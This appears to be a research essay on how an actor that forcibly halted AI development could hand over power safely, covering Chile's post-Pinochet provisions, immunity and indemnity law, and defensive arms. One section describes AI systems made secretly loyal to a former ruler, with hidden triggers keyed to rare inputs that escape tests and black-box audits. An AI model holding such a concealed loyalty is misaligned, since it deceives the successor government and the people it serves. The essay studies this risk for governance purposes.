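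Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, write that Pinochet relied on several things to shield his men from the trials he expected, including a 1978 amnesty law, a loyal Supreme Court, a rule that the elected president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and the military's influence through the National Security Council. The constitution also reserved nine Senate seats for appointed members. Besides protecting people from trial, these provisions gave the military and appointed senators a role in governing the country.

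The amnesty law was the closest to pure protection, because it barred certain prosecutions and nobody could use it to change economic policy. But it was only a law, so keeping it in force required allies in the courts and Congress.

Command of the army gave Pinochet both protection and power. The president could dismiss a commander only with a majority of the National Security Council, which after a 1989 reform consisted of four civilians and the four heads of the armed forces and national police. A majority therefore required at least one officer to vote against a colleague, so in practice Pinochet could stay, and he remained army chief until March 1998. He had also warned that he would overturn the democratic process if anyone touched his men. Montes and Vial doubt that he had enough support to do it, but nobody could be certain, and the Concertación's leaders settled for modest reforms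 and little justice.

Chile's appointed senators mainly exercised governing power. From 1990, nine of them sat with 38 elected members. Most constitutional amendments needed three fifths of the Senate, or 29 of 47 votes, so the nine could block one with ten elected colleagues. Ríos Álvarez's *La reforma de 2005 a la Constitución chilena* makes the same point about the original scheme, which had 26 elected senators. Under the first two elected presidents, the right-wing parties defeated at least four attempts to remove the undemocratic provisions. The National Security Council had a broader power on paper. It could formally object to any state body's act that it thought threatened national security or the constitutional order, but by 2005 it had never done so.

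The sceptic's argument largely holds in Chile. No foreign state had promised to defend the amnesty, so it depended on friendly judges, the army and a Senate where the regime's allies could block change. Those allies used their position for far more than protecting the amnesty.

The protections for individuals nevertheless failed first. A 1997 reform changed the Supreme Court's membership, and the new judges found ways around the amnesty. Between 1996 and 2005, courts convicted more than 60 officers, including Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police. Pinochet left the army and took a Senate seat for life, but British police then detained him in London for over a year in a case brought by a Spanish judge. Chilean law could not prevent this. He never went to prison in Chile, but he lost his influence.

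The provisions that governed the country lasted until 2005. By then Concertación presidents had influenced the choice of judges, commanders and appointed senators, and retired Concertación presidents were entitled to Senate seats for life. The right now had more to fear from the provisions than the left did, which is partly why it agreed to abolish them. Cumplido Cereceda, in *Reforma constitucional en Chile*, dates the law abolishing them to 18 August 2005 and sees it as completing the return to democracy that began with the 1988 plebiscite. MercoPress (2005) reported that the law let the president remove any commander, reduced the National Security Council to an advisory role, and ended appointed and lifetime seats from March 2006.

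Political scientists disagree about whether Chile's 1990 handover was real. Linz and Stepan argue in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that a democracy is by definition not consolidated while its military keeps "reserve domains", areas closed to the elected government. Montes and Vial reply that Chile was a stable democracy by 1994 at the latest, with its authoritarian provisions almost intact. The dispute is partly about definitions. Elected presidents ran the government from the start, but for fifteen years they could not dismiss the army's commander or rewrite the constitution without their opponents' consent. The Concertación did not always mind, since it could avoid awkward reforms and blame the Senate.

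Chile is only partly an encouraging precedent, because its entrenched provisions decayed for human reasons. Officers retired, the next generation needed the elected government for promotions and equipment, the political right split, and a foreign court intervened. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove or weaken several usual causes of political change, including ageing, internal rebellion and foreign intervention. AI systems don't age or need promotion, and a dominant enough actor may have no foreign court to fear. If a stabilizing actor entrenched itself with loyal AI systems instead of senators, there would be no good reason to expect the arrangement to end within fifteen years.

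### AI systems that stay loyal to the old holder

Everyone in Chile could read the constitution and count the appointed senators, but a stabilizing actor could keep power in a way that nobody can see, inside the AI systems it hands over. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, its "principal", without disclosing this.

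Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such loyalties could spread. The head of an AI project first replaces employees with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the one after it. Eventually, systems derived from these run ministries and control military robots, and they work normally until he tells them to act.

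Davidson and colleagues are concerned that someone could seize power using AI systems that are secretly loyal to them, but a ruler could use the same method to keep power after appearing to leave. This might even be easier, because the successor would expect to receive the actor's systems. Davidson and colleagues warn that inspectors could miss a secret loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the developer's, or if they cannot study the model's internal workings and training data. Both problems would be severe after a halt. The actor would have prevented everyone else from building comparable AI, so the successor might have only the actor's other systems to inspect them with.

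Testing can also miss a hidden loyalty. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a system might misbehave only on inputs that are hard to produce and easy to recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but if the product is long enough, nobody can work back to the primes. A system could obey whoever supplied the two factors of some 600-digit number and behave perfectly for everyone else, and testers could run it for years without finding the key. They would have to detect the loyalty by reading the model's internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably, or supervise the system closely and intervene when an unprecedented input appeared.

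Some of this already exists in a weak form. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can train secret loyalties into openly available models in ways that escape black-box audits, in which inspectors see only a model's inputs and outputs. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. These examples show that the basic technique works, but such models are still far from being able to run a ministry faithfully for a decade while waiting for an order.

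Models can also favour someone openly. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies'. The finding doesn't show that anyone intended the bias, but a successor has reason to worry about it because it might survive the transfer. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) points to a bias that depends on who the supervisor is. In 5,757 trials, eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company, and the results suggest that models reporting to the chief executive made choices that served the executive's personal incentives. If that pattern held after a handover, it could favour the successor, as long as the systems really reported to the successor. A former leader who stayed on as the systems' "adviser" might keep some of the benefit.

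The successor would have an advantage over an ordinary inspector because it would know that any secret loyalty was most likely to the former actor. Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties are easier to look for than general misbehaviour because they serve a specific principal. Inspectors could place the systems in thousands of simulated situations where the former actor's interests conflict with the successor's. These tests would be good at finding a general bias towards the former actor, but much worse at finding a loyalty that only a secret key can activate.

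Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised developer cannot control all of it. After a halt there might be only one supplier. To follow their advice, the successor would have to let a second team build advanced AI under strict supervision, which would relax the ban that the actor seized power to impose. The successor could instead delete the actor's systems and use weaker ones, but this would make the halt somewhat harder to enforce.

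Even an actor that had hidden nothing would suffer from being suspected of keeping control, since it could not easily prove that its systems contained no secret loyalties. A successor that feared a hidden off-switch might arrest the former leaders to learn the key or keep them from using it. So the actor has a selfish reason to open its training records and models to inspection before the handover, while it can still insist on how the inspectors will work.

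## Immunity from prosecution and indemnity against claims

Legal protection doesn't arm the former stabilizing actor, and it is easier to check than an AI system because the successor can read all of it. Governments have often granted it to people who broke the law while in power. It takes several forms, and an actor that bargained for the wrong one could still be prosecuted or sued.

### Four devices and one official

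Suppose a deputy minister orders a cyber operation that disables data centres in two foreign countries. In one country, the cooling fails and causes a fire that kills two technicians. Years later, her government hands over power, and prosecutors and lawyers begin looking into what she did.

Immunity would stop a court from hearing a case against someone who halted dangerous AI development, although the operation would remain a crime. The immunity usually belongs to that person's state, which can waive it. International law gives officials some immunity without any special promise. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister, because foreign criminal courts may not try a serving foreign minister. After leaving office, a foreign minister keeps immunity only for official acts. A deputy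 minister may not have full immunity even while in office.

An amnesty removes criminal liability for a category of past offences, such as those committed to halt AI development between two dates. The families of technicians harmed in the halt could still sue the actor unless the amnesty also covered civil claims.

A statute of indemnity makes past unlawful acts lawful, or bars all proceedings over them. Britain's Indemnity Act 1920 stopped most lawsuits over what officials had done in good faith for the country's defence in the First World War, and gave some of the people they had harmed a right to compensation instead.

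Under a contractual indemnity, another party agrees to bear the actor's losses. Data centre owners can still sue the actor and win, but the other party pays the damages and usually the legal fees.

If her own country granted each device, she would be in the following position.

| Device | Prosecutors at home | Owners suing at home | Police in the country where the technicians died |
|---|---|---|---|
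| Immunity | Cannot try her while it lasts | Cannot sue her, if it covers civil cases | Can arrest her, unless international law also makes her immune |
| Amnesty | Cannot charge her | Can usually sue her | Can arrest her |
| Statute of indemnity | Cannot charge her, if it covers crimes | Cannot sue her | Can usually arrest her |
| Contractual indemnity | Can try her | Can sue her, but somebody else pays | Can arrest her |

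All four are weakest in the last column, though one old case shows how an indemnity can work abroad. In 1865 Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, brutally put down a rebellion, and the island's legislature then passed an act of indemnity. Phillips sued him in England for assault and false imprisonment. In 1870 the English court rejected the claim because the law of the place where Eyre acted had made his conduct lawful. The judges did not think the indemnity was invalid because Eyre himself had assented to it as governor. By their reasoning, the deputy minister needs a statute from each of the two countries where the data centres stood, which her own parliament cannot pass.

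### Whom a treaty binds

A stabilizing actor could ask for a treaty instead, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If thirty governments promised not to prosecute the deputy minister, the courts of every other country could ignore the promise. A domestic amnesty does not bind foreign courts either, and Pinochet was arrested in London despite the amnesty in Chile.

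The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It would probably have no jurisdiction over a peacetime cyber operation, but an actor that bombed data centres during a war could face a charge of attacking civilian property. Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, high office is no defence, and an official's immunity does not stop the court from trying her.

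Article 98 of the Rome Statute limits only what the International Criminal Court may ask of its member states. The court may not request a suspect's surrender if the member would then have to violate another state's diplomatic immunity, or an agreement that requires the "sending State" to consent to the surrender. In 2019 the court's appeal judges read the part on immunity narrowly and held that Jordan should have arrested Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited. Even where Article 98 applies, it protects the suspect only in the country bound by the immunity or agreement. The case stays open, and the statute sets no time limit for prosecution.

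A state is better protected against civil claims abroad than its officials or a company. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Two years later Italy's constitutional court refused to give effect to that ruling, and Italian judges continued to hear such claims even though Italy accepted state immunity as a rule of international law. People were still pursuing the claims more than seventy years after the war, and in 2022 the Italian government set up a fund to pay them. A stabilizing company would not have state immunity. Owners could sue it wherever a court accepted jurisdiction and collect from its property there.

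### Two years of protection from the Security Council

The United States, which never joined the ICC, has tried harder than any other country to shield its personnel from the court. In 2002 it threatened to veto UN peacekeeping missions if the court could prosecute American soldiers serving in them. Article 16 of the Rome Statute lets the UN Security Council make the court hold off for twelve months at a time, and the Council relied on it that July when it passed Resolution 1422. The resolution asked the court not to pursue current or former personnel of states outside the ICC over acts connected with UN-authorised operations. According to the United Nations summary, the Council intended to renew the request every 1 July for as long as necessary, and barred UN member states from acting inconsistently with it.

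The vote was unanimous, but it followed weeks of wrangling (UN News, *Security Council asks ICC not to bring cases against peacekeepers*, 2002). Critics argued that the drafters had meant Article 16 for specific cases, not for exempting a whole class of people in advance (Crimes of War, 2002). Mexico's ambassador reportedly stormed out and left his deputy to vote.

Support then shrank quickly. In June 2003 the Council renewed the exemption in Resolution 1487 by twelve votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned against making renewal an annual routine (United Nations, 2003). Campaigners lobbied governments throughout. Coalition for the ICC's *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422/1487* (2016) includes a paper by Amnesty International that calls the first resolution unlawful and urges the Council not to renew it.

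The exemption came up for renewal in 2004, shortly after news broke that American soldiers had abused prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch (2004) cited the abuse when it urged Britain not to back another renewal. According to a report on the news site Scoop, Washington had offered a compromise text describing the renewal as the last, and Annan's appeal against renewal had influenced many governments. On 23 June the United States gave up seeking renewal after it became clear that it lacked the votes. Resolution 1487 lapsed a week later, ending the protection after two years.

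The United States, the most powerful country in the world, could not keep this guarantee because the exemption ended unless nine of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, and the United States could not use its veto to force a renewal. If the Council had been able to grant an exemption with no end date, the United States could have vetoed any attempt to repeal it. A former stabilizing actor might need protection for forty years. If each annual renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the chance that all forty would pass would be about 13%. For a 90% chance that all forty would pass, each vote would need about a 99.7% chance.

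RFE/RL (2004) reported that the United States dropped the resolution partly because it had secured bilateral protections with nearly 90 states. In these "Article 98 agreements", a government promises not to hand Americans over to the ICC without US consent. Congress threatened to end military aid to many of the ICC members that refused to sign. The European Union objected that Article 98 covers only people whom a state has sent abroad on official business, not every citizen.

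Ninety separate agreements would have one advantage over a Security Council resolution for a former stabilizing actor, since no single vote could end them all. But each agreement covers only the signatory's territory and only surrender to the ICC, so the signatory's own courts could still try the person. The United States could also still punish a government that broke its agreement, by cutting aid or in other ways. A stabilizing actor could extract similar agreements just before the handover, when its influence was greatest, but afterwards it would have no aid to withhold.

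### Order 17 in Iraq

Before giving up power in Iraq, the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed the country after the 2003 invasion, gave itself an immunity that its successor was legally free to repeal. The first version of its Order 17 relied on the rule that an occupied country's courts have no jurisdiction over the occupying forces. That justification would expire when the occupation ended, which was due to happen on 30 June 2004. A treaty could not yet replace it, because Iraq's transitional law did not allow the interim government to conclude one on this subject.

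The Authority's head, Paul Bremer, therefore decided to extend the immunity by decree. A cable to Washington, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Amendment of CPA Order No. 17* (2004), describes how he raised the matter with the incoming prime minister, Ayad Allawi, on 10 June. Allawi asked to compare a short draft with a long one to judge the political consequences, and on 14 June he chose the long one. Bremer's officials had told him that the interim government or an elected one could rescind the order, like any other order of the Authority. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) issued the final text on 27 June, one day before it dissolved, according to the German research institute SWP (2004).

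Under the revised order, Iraqi officials could not arrest or detain the foreign forces, the Authority or their staff, or bring criminal, civil or administrative proceedings against them. Their property was also immune. Contractors were immune only for acts they performed under the terms of their contracts, but if the government that had sent a contractor certified that an act fell within the contract, Iraqi courts had to accept that as conclusive. Only that government could waive the immunity, and only in writing. Bremer included a clause that the immunity was "not for the benefit of the individuals concerned", so a soldier had no right to keep it if his own government wanted him tried in Iraq.

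The order also gave the foreign forces control over the entrances and security of the International Zone in central Baghdad, where much of the government worked. It exempted them from taxes on local purchases for official use and barred the Iraqi government from reassigning their radio frequencies without the commander's agreement.

Any Iraqi parliament could have ended these protections with an ordinary law. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) confirmed in a separate order that its decrees would stay in force only until Iraqi legislation changed them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iraq Withdrawal/Status of Forces Agreement*, the interim government did not change Order 17, and the 2005 constitution kept existing laws in force, presumably including this one.

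On 16 September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater opened fire at Nisour Square, a crowded traffic circle in Baghdad, and killed 17 Iraqis. They reportedly believed that insurgents were attacking them. PBS's *Iraqis Move to End Contractor Immunity in Blackwater Backlash* (2007) describes growing public anger and Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's promise to push through a law cancelling Order 17. His cabinet approved the bill on 30 October. More than two months later, in *Iraq* (2008), Human Rights Watch was still urging parliament to pass it, while parliament struggled to assemble enough members to vote on anything contentious.

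The UN mandate for the foreign troops in Iraq ran out at the end of 2008, and Maliki had told the Security Council that the mandate's latest extension would be its last. The United States therefore needed Iraq's agreement to stay. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Iraq*, in force from 1 January 2009, gave Iraq the primary right to try contractors working for the American forces. Soldiers kept most of their protection, because Iraq had the primary right to try them only for grave, premeditated crimes committed off base and off duty, and American officers certified who had been on duty.

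Blackwater's guards had worked for the State Department, so it was unclear whether the new clause applied to firms like theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* presumes that Iraq had exclusive jurisdiction over such contractors, because they no longer had any protection from it. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2011) still found their legal position unclear two years later.

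### Whether law or troops kept Order 17 alive

The presence of foreign troops was at least part of the reason the immunity survived. Iraqi politicians could have repealed it at any time, but for four and a half years they depended on those troops to keep the insurgency from overthrowing them, and the Americans would not stay without legal protection. This dependence seems to have mattered a lot, because by 2011, when Iraq's leaders felt less need for American soldiers, they would not have parliament grant them immunity. Talks about keeping a smaller force broke down largely over immunity, and the last soldiers left that December.

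But contractors lost their immunity while well over 100,000 American soldiers were still in the country, so the presence of troops was not enough to preserve it either. The 2007 repeal bill stalled in a parliament that could barely meet; the army did not block it. Order 17 seems to have lasted mostly because keeping it required no action. Once the mandate's expiry forced both governments to agree on something new, Iraq dropped the protection its voters hated most and kept the part the Americans insisted on.

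The treatment of past acts matters more for a stabilizing actor, and Order 17's protection for them proved more durable. The UN working group found that the immunity had prevented prosecutions in Iraqi courts, and that victims of violations between 2003 and 2009 were still waiting for justice in 2011. The Nisour Square guards were prosecuted in the United States, where a judge threw out the charges in 2009, an appeals court revived them, and a jury convicted four of the men in 2014. The four went to prison, and President Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

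The comparison makes legal immunity look more reliable than it might be for a former stabilizing actor. The United States was far stronger than Iraq after the handover, and its officials went home to a country that would not extradite them. When a Baghdad court issued an arrest warrant for Trump in January 2021 over the killing of an Iraqi militia commander, nobody carried it out. A former stabilizing actor might have no army that its successor needed, and if the successor were a world authority, there might be nowhere out of its reach. An immunity like Order 17 would then last only as long as nobody had a strong reason to repeal it.

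### Who pays the claims

Two American laws show how a government can take on the cost of claims that would otherwise ruin a company.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private firms to build nuclear power stations by limiting what they would owe after an accident. The operator buys private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. The operator's liability is capped at the combined total, about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that isn't enough, but has not committed to an amount. The scheme does not cover damage from an act of war, damage to the plant itself, or workers' compensation claims by the operator's staff. People living near planned reactors challenged the cap, fearing that it would leave them uncompensated, but the Supreme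 Court upheld it in 1978.

The government also indemnifies the contractors that run its own nuclear facilities, but the contractors' managers can still go to prison if they knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule and cause an accident.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise defence contracts on terms that ordinary procurement law would forbid. The government uses it to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks that insurance does not cover. The Treasury pays, without a cap unless the contract sets one. The standard clause excludes losses caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the company's senior managers. It also lets the government take over the defence of a claim. The power exists only during a declared national emergency and for six months afterwards, but the United States has been in one continuously for decades.

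Neither law would fit a stabilizing company without large changes. A halt is deliberate, and its victims might call it an act of war. If the government had ordered the company to disable foreign data centres, its managers could argue that they had not committed misconduct, but a company acting on its own initiative would have no contract to rely on. If a halt destroyed $2 trillion worth of chips and buildings, a fund the size of Price-Anderson's would also cover less than 1% of the loss.

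An indemnity also depends on the payer being able and willing to pay. After a handover, the payer would probably be the successor, which is who the former actor is worried about. Two Supreme Court decisions from 1996 suggest how far a company could enforce a government's promises. Hercules, which had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government contracts, asked the government to reimburse what it had paid to settle with Vietnam veterans. It lost because its contracts contained no promise to indemnify it. In the Winstar case, regulators had agreed to let investors who rescued failing savings banks count part of the cost as capital. Congress then changed the rules, and the court held the government liable for damages. So an explicit promise can survive a change in the law where courts are independent enough to rule against the government. A successor could still avoid paying by packing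 its courts, or it could run out of money.

Compensation can still reduce the number of people who want revenge, which immunity cannot do. In the earlier model, a successor retaliated because it would gain 20 and expected a penalty of only 15. Part of that gain came from the votes of people whose property the halt had destroyed. If compensation satisfied enough of them to bring the gain down to 14, the successor would keep its promise with no change in the penalty. The British act of 1920 combined immunity with compensation by barring some claimants from the courts and paying them instead. A successor may well find a guarantee easier to defend in public if it pays the victims rather than only blocking their claims.

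Compensation does nothing about prison or armed attack, though, and the families of the dead technicians might accept it and still want a trial.

### The objection that protection makes seizing power cheaper

An advance promise to protect whoever halts dangerous AI would encourage the sincere plans that Critch opposes, and it would also make seizing power less risky for people with other motives. Fear of prison or ruin may be holding some of them back, and anyone could claim to be preventing a catastrophe. A published promise would also help them recruit staff and investors.

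Refusing all protection might not do much to deter an ambitious group, because the refusal is hard to believe. If someone held extraordinary power and offered to leave in return for immunity, even a government that had sworn never to bargain would be under heavy pressure to accept, and the group could foresee this. But a likely bargain is still worth less to the group than a written promise, so the objection to promising immunity still has some force.

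The usual reply is to protect only an actor that used proportionate means, disclosed what it had done and really handed over its power. How well this works depends on how reliably someone can check those conditions. Suppose that two groups would each gain 12 from halting AI by force, but each expects to lose 15 to retaliation, so neither acts. A promise of protection that cuts the expected loss to 5 would tempt both, including the one that intends to abuse its position. If the protection is conditional and the abusive group expects a tribunal to expose it half the time, its expected loss is 10, and it still goes ahead. It would hold back only if it thought its chance of exposure was above 70%.

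South Africa attached conditions of this kind to amnesty after apartheid. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes if the applicant disclosed all the relevant facts, and it had to consider whether the act was proportionate to the political aim. Amnesty also ended civil claims, a rule the Constitutional Court upheld in 1996. The commission refused most of about 7,000 applications, but prosecutors afterwards tried very few of the people who had been refused or had never applied, so the threat of prosecution was weak. Unlike those applicants, who no longer controlled the state, a stabilizing actor would still be in power when it learned the conditions and could reject them.

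Actual handover is the easiest condition to apply, because the protection can begin on the day inspectors confirm the transfer. Disclosure is harder to check, but if the discovery of a hidden off-switch voids the protection, former leaders have a reason to reveal it before they leave. A hostile successor might plant the evidence, so a court it does not control has to decide whether the protection is void.

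Proportionality is the hardest test to apply. If the halt prevented a catastrophe, a tribunal would have to judge from forecasts whether disabling two data centres was necessary or whether a warning would have been enough. An actor that expected to fail this test would have good reason to stay in power. One compromise is to have an actor that used excessive force lose its indemnity against claims but keep its immunity from prosecution. Governments that have joined the conventions against genocide and torture could not lawfully extend that immunity to those crimes, because they have promised to punish them.

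### How much power legal protection leaves behind

The five questions from the previous section separate legal protections that only shield people from those that let the former actor keep governing.

| Question | Immunity for acts before the handover | Resolution 1422 | Order 17 | Uncapped indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Stop trials over the halt | Delay ICC cases for a year | Stop arrests, trials and claims, and control bases and radio frequencies | Pay damages and legal costs |
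| Who triggers it? | A defendant, before a judge | The Security Council, by vote | The sending state, by certificate | The former actor, by presenting a claim |
| Any use but defence? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, it covered future acts too | Yes, if the actor can run up costs |
| Who can revoke it? | The legislature that passed it, unless a constitution prevents it | The Council | The Iraqi parliament | The payer, by refusing to pay |
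| When does it end? | At the protected person's death | After twelve months | On repeal, or when the mandate ended | When the contract provides |

The most important distinction is whether immunity covers only acts before the handover or also later ones, because immunity for later acts would let the actor break the law without being prosecuted. Order 17 gave Blackwater's guards immunity in advance for acts under their contract, so the Iraqi state could not try them after the Nisour Square killings. If a former stabilizing company had the same immunity while it ran data centres for the successor, the successor could not enforce its laws against its most important supplier.

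A judge should decide whether an act was part of the halt, because an actor that can certify its own acts can extend its immunity to anything it does. An indemnity needs a cap, or a rule that the payer controls how claims are settled, so that the former actor cannot use up the successor's budget.

With those limits, legal protection leaves a former stabilizing actor with almost no power. But a successor determined to retaliate can usually repeal the protection, ignore it or refuse to pay the indemnity.

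## Keeping the means of self-defence

A law protects a former stabilizing actor only while the successor obeys that law. An actor that kept its own weapons, guards and computer defences could resist a successor that broke the law, so this option requires the least trust in anyone's promises.

If the actor keeps some means of defending itself, its successor can expect to gain less by retaliating. Suppose the successor would gain 20 by seizing the actor's data centres, but the defences would stop nine raids in ten. The expected gain falls to 2, so even a small penalty would deter the successor. A later government that never signed the deal would face the same defences. The successor has to know roughly how strong the defences are, because a government that underestimates them may attack anyway.

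Force does not help against lawsuits or arrests abroad, and it suits states better than companies. A company would need guards who could repel its host country's police, and few governments would tolerate that.

An actor that keeps enough force to defend itself gives up less power, which eases the commitment problem, but its successor must then trust it to use that force only for defence.

### Telling defence from offence

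When one state arms to make itself safer, it often makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn although nobody wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Its severity depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons can be told apart, every state can be safe at once. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, states still alarm one another, though each can answer a neighbour's build-up with a smaller one. If the weapons can be told apart but attack is easier, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning of aggression, but they may be unable to afford an adequate defence.

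Fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive weapon because they cannot move. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. Even a fort can help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of Central Europe would change their foreign policies because they would see that France could no longer march into Germany.

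A former stabilizing actor would probably want to keep some of the following assets.

| Asset | Defensive use | Coercive use | Can outsiders tell which? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) | Run systems that spot and repel attacks | Run systems that plan attacks or design weapons | Hardly |
| Compute (AI chips and data centres) | Run the defensive systems | Train stronger systems | They can count chips, but not easily see what the chips do |
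| Cyber defence | Find and repair flaws in the actor's software | Exploit the same flaws in other people's software | Only partly |
| Missile defence | Stop incoming missiles | Attack others without fear of reply | They can identify the weapon, but not the owner's plans |
| Guarded territory | Keep out troops and police | Launch attacks, or hide banned research | Mostly, if inspectors can enter |

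Model weights are the worst asset to leave with the actor. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The actor could turn a model that passed inspection as purely defensive into an offensive one soon after the inspectors left, and could hide a copy on a few disks. But weights are of little use without chips, and a large stock of chips is much harder to hide, so limiting the actor's compute is a more practical safeguard than certifying its models.

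A missile interceptor can't destroy a city, but a state that could stop every missile aimed at it would have much less reason to hold back from attacking others. Guarded territory can also make attacks easier. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept two base areas covering about 3% of the island, and British aircraft have since flown from them to bomb targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

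### How much force would be enough

A simple calculation shows how much power an actor would have to keep. Let s be its share of all military power in the world, and let d be the number of attacking units that one defending unit can hold off. Everyone else has 1 − s. The actor is safe against all of them together if

s × d ≥ 1 − s

which means that s must be at least 1 / (d + 1).

The same weapons may also work in attack. If they do, and other states defend themselves equally well, the actor could overrun any state whose share of world power is below s / d, unless others came to its aid. The third column below gives that threshold. The last column covers the case where the attackers never unite and at most a third of the others' power is used against the actor at once. The actor then needs a share of 1 / (3d + 1) to defend itself.

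| d | Share needed against everyone else combined | Largest state the actor could then overrun | Share needed if only a third of the others' power attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Half of world power | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1% | 3.6% |

The United States accounts for roughly a third of the world's military spending and China for about an eighth. If each unit of the actor's forces could hold off three attacking units, the actor would still have to be one of the two strongest military powers on earth to be safe from everyone, so the handover would not be complete. If each unit could hold off nine (d = 9), the actor could be about as strong as China is now, and much weaker if its enemies were divided. As defence gets easier, the actor's ability to bully other states falls even faster than the share of military power it needs, so a technology that favoured defence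 would help the successor as well as the actor.

The calculation assumes that a single number can measure military power, that d is the same for every kind of attack and every size of force, and that attackers send everything they have. Real attackers would keep some forces at home, which lowers the share the actor needs. But an enemy would attack the weakest point, so an actor with strong missile defences and weaker cyber defences would have to calculate its share using the value of d for cyber attacks. Nobody knows what that value would be between advanced AI systems.

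Distance usually raises d. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a limit of three large warships for every five American ones, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. At that ratio, Japan was safe in its own waters if each of its ships there was worth about 1.7 American ships that had crossed an ocean without bases on the way. Many Japanese admirals doubted that their ships had this advantage and wanted seven for every ten American ones, which would have lowered the required value to about 1.4.

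The former actor's defences protect it less as others grow more powerful. Suppose d is 9 and the actor keeps 25% of all power, so its defences can hold off three times what everyone else has. If the others' power then grows by 10% a year while the actor's stays the same, they could overcome its defences in less than twelve years. To stay safe for forty years, the actor would have to start with about 83% of all power. If the others grew by only 2% a year, it could start with about 20%. Defences that are never modernised therefore protect the actor for long only if military technology advances slowly. Otherwise the terms of the handover would have to let the actor modernise, and it might want to do so with the kind of advanced AI it had stopped others from building.

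A state can also deter an attack that it couldn't repel. Nuclear missiles on submarines are hard to find and can devastate an attacker's cities, but they are poorly suited to destroying the other side's submarines. A small number could therefore keep a state safe without giving it much hope of conquest. The threat to use them is believable in response to an invasion but much less so in a dispute over taxes, because using them would invite the state's own destruction. But this option might be worthless to an actor that had held a complete advantage. Its successor would inherit the sensors and missile defences that had made nuclear weapons useless against the actor, unless the actor destroyed them before it left.

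### Weapons that can only defend

An active shield is a weapon system that can fire only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in the 1980s. Older weapons useful in defence were also useful in attack, but he thought that advanced technology could produce weapons that sense their circumstances before they act. Patell and Guest discuss active shields as a way for a dominant United States to reassure its rivals. The nearest precedent they find is the electronic lock that stops a soldier from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, but a shield would have to restrain the whole government that owns it.

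They set three conditions:

- Other states must be able to verify that the weapons really are shields, that nobody has tampered with them, and that the owner isn't building unrestricted replacements.
- Shields must make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal, since rivals would take little comfort from them if the owner also had plenty of ordinary missiles.
- Neither side can easily deceive the shields about whether an attack is happening. The owner might fake an attack in order to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one so that they stayed locked.

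An actor that has just handed over power would find it easier than a dominant state to make shields a large enough part of its arsenal, because it could give the successor all its other weapons. Verification might also be easier, because inspectors would watch a few known sites instead of a superpower's whole military. But the inspectors would work for the government the shields are meant to stop, and they could report the weak points. The actor would want them to see enough to confirm that the weapons are purely defensive, but not enough to plan a raid.

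Deception would be the hardest problem. Patell and Guest note that hiding an attack may need only jamming, which could be easier than forging convincing evidence of one. They also expect each side to argue for firing rules it secretly knows how to exploit. In a handover, the two sides would also disagree about what counts as an attack. Missiles clearly do, but it is less clear whether a shield should stop a naval blockade, an intrusion into the actor's computers, or police officers with a valid arrest warrant. Firing on the police would put the former leaders above the law, but if the shield didn't fire on them, the successor could send soldiers in police uniforms.

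A geographic limit avoids much of this. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile programmed to disable itself if it enters a particular country's airspace, even though its target there is well within range. The weapon needs only to track its own location, whereas a rule against striking first would require it to determine who started the fighting, from evidence that both sides have reason to falsify. Hostile governments are also more likely to agree on a boundary than on a definition of aggression.

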